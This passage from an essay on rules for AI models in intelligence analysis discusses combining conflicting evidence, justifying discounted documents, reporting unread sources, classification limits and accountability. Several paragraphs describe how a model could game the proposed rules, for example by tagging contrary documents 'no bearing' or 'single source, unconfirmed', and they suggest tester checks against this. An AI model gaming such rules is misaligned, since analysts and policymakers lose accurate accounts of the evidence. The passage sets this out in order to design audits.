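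Voting would be a bad way to combine evidence about the plant, because if 40 reports point towards reopening and 10 point against it, the vote is 40 to 10 no matter what those 10 contain.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) replaced the vote with discussion. Each agent answered from a single document, an aggregator summarised the answers, and the agents could revise theirs after seeing the summary. With GPT-4o-mini, this beat joint reading by 11.5 points on questions with several valid answers. In a test of resistance to misinformation with Llama 3.3 70B, the aggregator added 19 points and the repeated rounds added 5.3, which suggests that most of the effort should go into the combining step. Every method did worse when one answer had many more supporting documents than another, as in a file where contrary reports are outnumbered,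 though the drop was smaller with discussion.

Longer reasoning may be a simpler way to get much of the same effect. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting models reason at greater length reduces position bias when they answer from several documents. Separate reading may therefore add little accuracy with the strongest current models. A better reason to use it is that it leaves a record for every document, made before the model has reached a conclusion that could bias the record. The model could still follow the rule only superficially by marking most documents "no bearing", so an analyst should read a random sample of those documents without seeing the forms.

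### Giving a reason for discounting a document

> After recording a likelihood ratio, the model may reduce the weight of a contrary document only if it records a reason. The reason must cite a fact about the document or its source, and the model must apply it equally to supporting documents.

This clause is aimed at models like GPT-5-mini, which usually recognised that an update weakened its conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. No experiment has shown that requiring a written reason corrects this. The reason also isn't good evidence of what caused the judgment, because models are poor at identifying which documents influenced them. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners, refuses to rely on a model's account of its reasoning on much the same grounds. A written reason is still useful as a claim that someone else can check.

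The note on each contrary document can be short. The agents in *TRACE* justify each document they accept in at most 120 characters, and a similar limit would leave room for a note such as "Clerk heard of the stoppage from a driver and did not see the delivery log." A reviewer would read perhaps 150 words for ten contrary documents.

A model can most easily meet the wording of the clause while defeating its purpose by writing "single source, unconfirmed" beside every contrary document. A tester can check whether the model applied the same reason to documents that support its conclusion. If the imagery of new roofing also comes from a single source and kept its full weight, the model has broken the clause. A model could also avoid giving any reason by assigning a low ratio at the first reading, so analysts should set ranges for some of the ratios themselves. Even a specific, sincere reason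 can be wrong, as was the analysts' reason for dismissing the explanation that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets.

### Reporting what the system did not read

> The report states how many documents the search returned, how many the model read, which archives the system could not search, and when it last searched. It also names the strongest contrary document.

For the missile plant, the statement might be: "The system read 212 of the 5,000 reports in this file. It could not search other agencies' archives, and last searched on 1 December. The strongest evidence against reopening is a depot clerk's report that fuel deliveries have stopped." That takes about 40 words, or 2.5 percent of a 1,600-word assessment. There is little direct evidence on whether policymakers would take notice of it. The statement is empty if the system could have written it before starting work. For example, "not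 all sources were available" is true of every report.

Existing rules on citing AI don't require such a statement. The most detailed is Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which implements Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. ODNI issued the current version on 2 December 2024, replacing a non-public 2017 standard, according to Federal News Network. The new version governs the citation of public and commercial information, including in all-source analysis, and is the first to cover AI. It is less clear how it applies when a model has read only secret reports.

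Pangea Research explains in a guide to the standard that it treats an AI tool as a source. Analysts must give enough detail for a reader to judge the tool's contribution, since its output can change with the model version, the prompt's wording and any standing instructions. Babel Street, which sells open-source intelligence tools, gives a sample citation that names the platform and includes the full prompt, a request for a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. This shows the reader that the request favoured one publication, but not what the search passed over.

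The standard's record-keeping rule has a similar gap. Analysts must preserve a record of any quickly changing source that helped shape the product's conclusions, and keep it for at least a year. A contrary web page that the model ignored did not shape the conclusions, so nobody has to keep a record of it, and the page may be gone by the time an auditor looks.

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists a provision that requires the Director of National Intelligence to brief Congress on whether the directives, including 203 and 206, give analysts enough guidance on using AI.

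### Secrecy, deadlines and large files

Some documents are in compartments, restricted sets of secret information closed even to most people with a high clearance. In Directive 505, ODNI preserves exemptions from "discovery", meaning the ability of other officers to learn that the information exists. A system can't report that a document is missing if the document's existence is hidden from it. It can only list the archives it searched, and sometimes even that list may be secret.

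Directive 505 also gives agencies a reason to keep compartmented documents away from the model. If an AI system could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output by default takes the highest classification of any of that data. Adding one tightly held cable to the file could therefore prevent the policymaker who asked for the assessment from reading any of it. An agency could run a second copy of the system inside the compartment and pass out only a likelihood ratio, but anyone who saw a ratio of 10 against reopening could infer that someone has a good source. An officer with access to both sides would have to decide what to release.

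Deadlines are less of an obstacle to reading than they seem, because the software can run separate readings at the same time. Reading 200 reports separately, with 500 tokens of instructions each, takes about 313,000 input tokens, compared with 213,000 for the reports alone. At that rate, all 5,000 reports in the file would take about 7.8 million tokens, less than a twentieth of what the full leave-one-out test on 200 documents takes. For a file of this size, an agency could skip the search and have the model read everything, which would remove the loss at the finding stage. The four million articles in the RAGTIME collection would take more than 6 billion tokens, so the system would still need a search for a collection that large.

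People's time is much scarcer. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* recalls that Sherman Kent, who helped establish the CIA's analytic methods, considered both incomplete and late analysis useless. It leaves analysts and managers to balance completeness against timeliness. The specification could list in advance what to drop when time is short. With two hours, an agency might drop repeated runs in different orders and most of the human sampling, but keep the opposite searches and the statement of what the system left unread.

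Readers who need a short product can have one if the forms and reasons stay in an attached record. Some practitioners would make the record the main product. *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes a searchable log that customers can query at any time, and *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), from the CIA's journal, proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination run at the same time. If analysis never stops, every answer needs its own date and statement of coverage, because there is no finished report to include them in.

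### Who should carry the duty

McMahon wants the duty to stay with the human analyst. The proposed addition to Directive 203 would require analysts who use generative AI to "rely on their own, independent judgment" and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The wording deliberately covers only judgments, not the data AI may have processed beforehand, because analysts often can't know where AI affected their search results. That seems fair to the analyst, but it exempts the stage at which the electricity contract disappeared. McMahon also cites studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own, which is a reason to doubt that human review is enough.

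Others put more of the duty on the tools. *The Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* recommends building the analytic standards into AI software. Schlickenmaier, in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, calls for investment and policy changes to remake tradecraft around software, and warns that the agencies could otherwise become obsolete. *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes that software handle the volume while analysts make the judgments. The software records each judgment as an analyst makes it, and nobody may revise the record, so that the agency can later score it against events. The paper comes from practitioners who are building such a system, and it concedes that the system has no long track record. This division of labour also becomes difficult with 5,000 documents, since analysts can't judge each one by hand.

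A third option is to train or instruct the model to seek out and acknowledge contrary evidence on its own. Good training could help in situations that no clause covers, though not with a document that the search never returned. According to Defense One, the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and instructions written separately for each could easily become inconsistent.

Part of this disagreement comes from treating the duty as a single task. Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation. On that view, an agency that uses an AI analyst is delegating some of the work again. Its staff remain accountable for the result under Directive 505, but that leaves open who does each check. Software is best at counting. It can block a draft if the search returned 212 documents and only 211 have forms, but it can't determine whether "single source" is a good reason for discounting the fuel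 report. The model has to assign most of the weights, because nobody else reads the whole file.

The human reviewer could then read the ten strongest contrary documents in full before signing the assessment. Reading ten 800-word documents would take about 40 minutes, which fits even a two-hour deadline. The agency would also have to repeat its tests of all four clauses whenever it changed the model. Directive 505 requires agencies to test their AI for unexpected shifts in performance, though it lets each agency decide how often.
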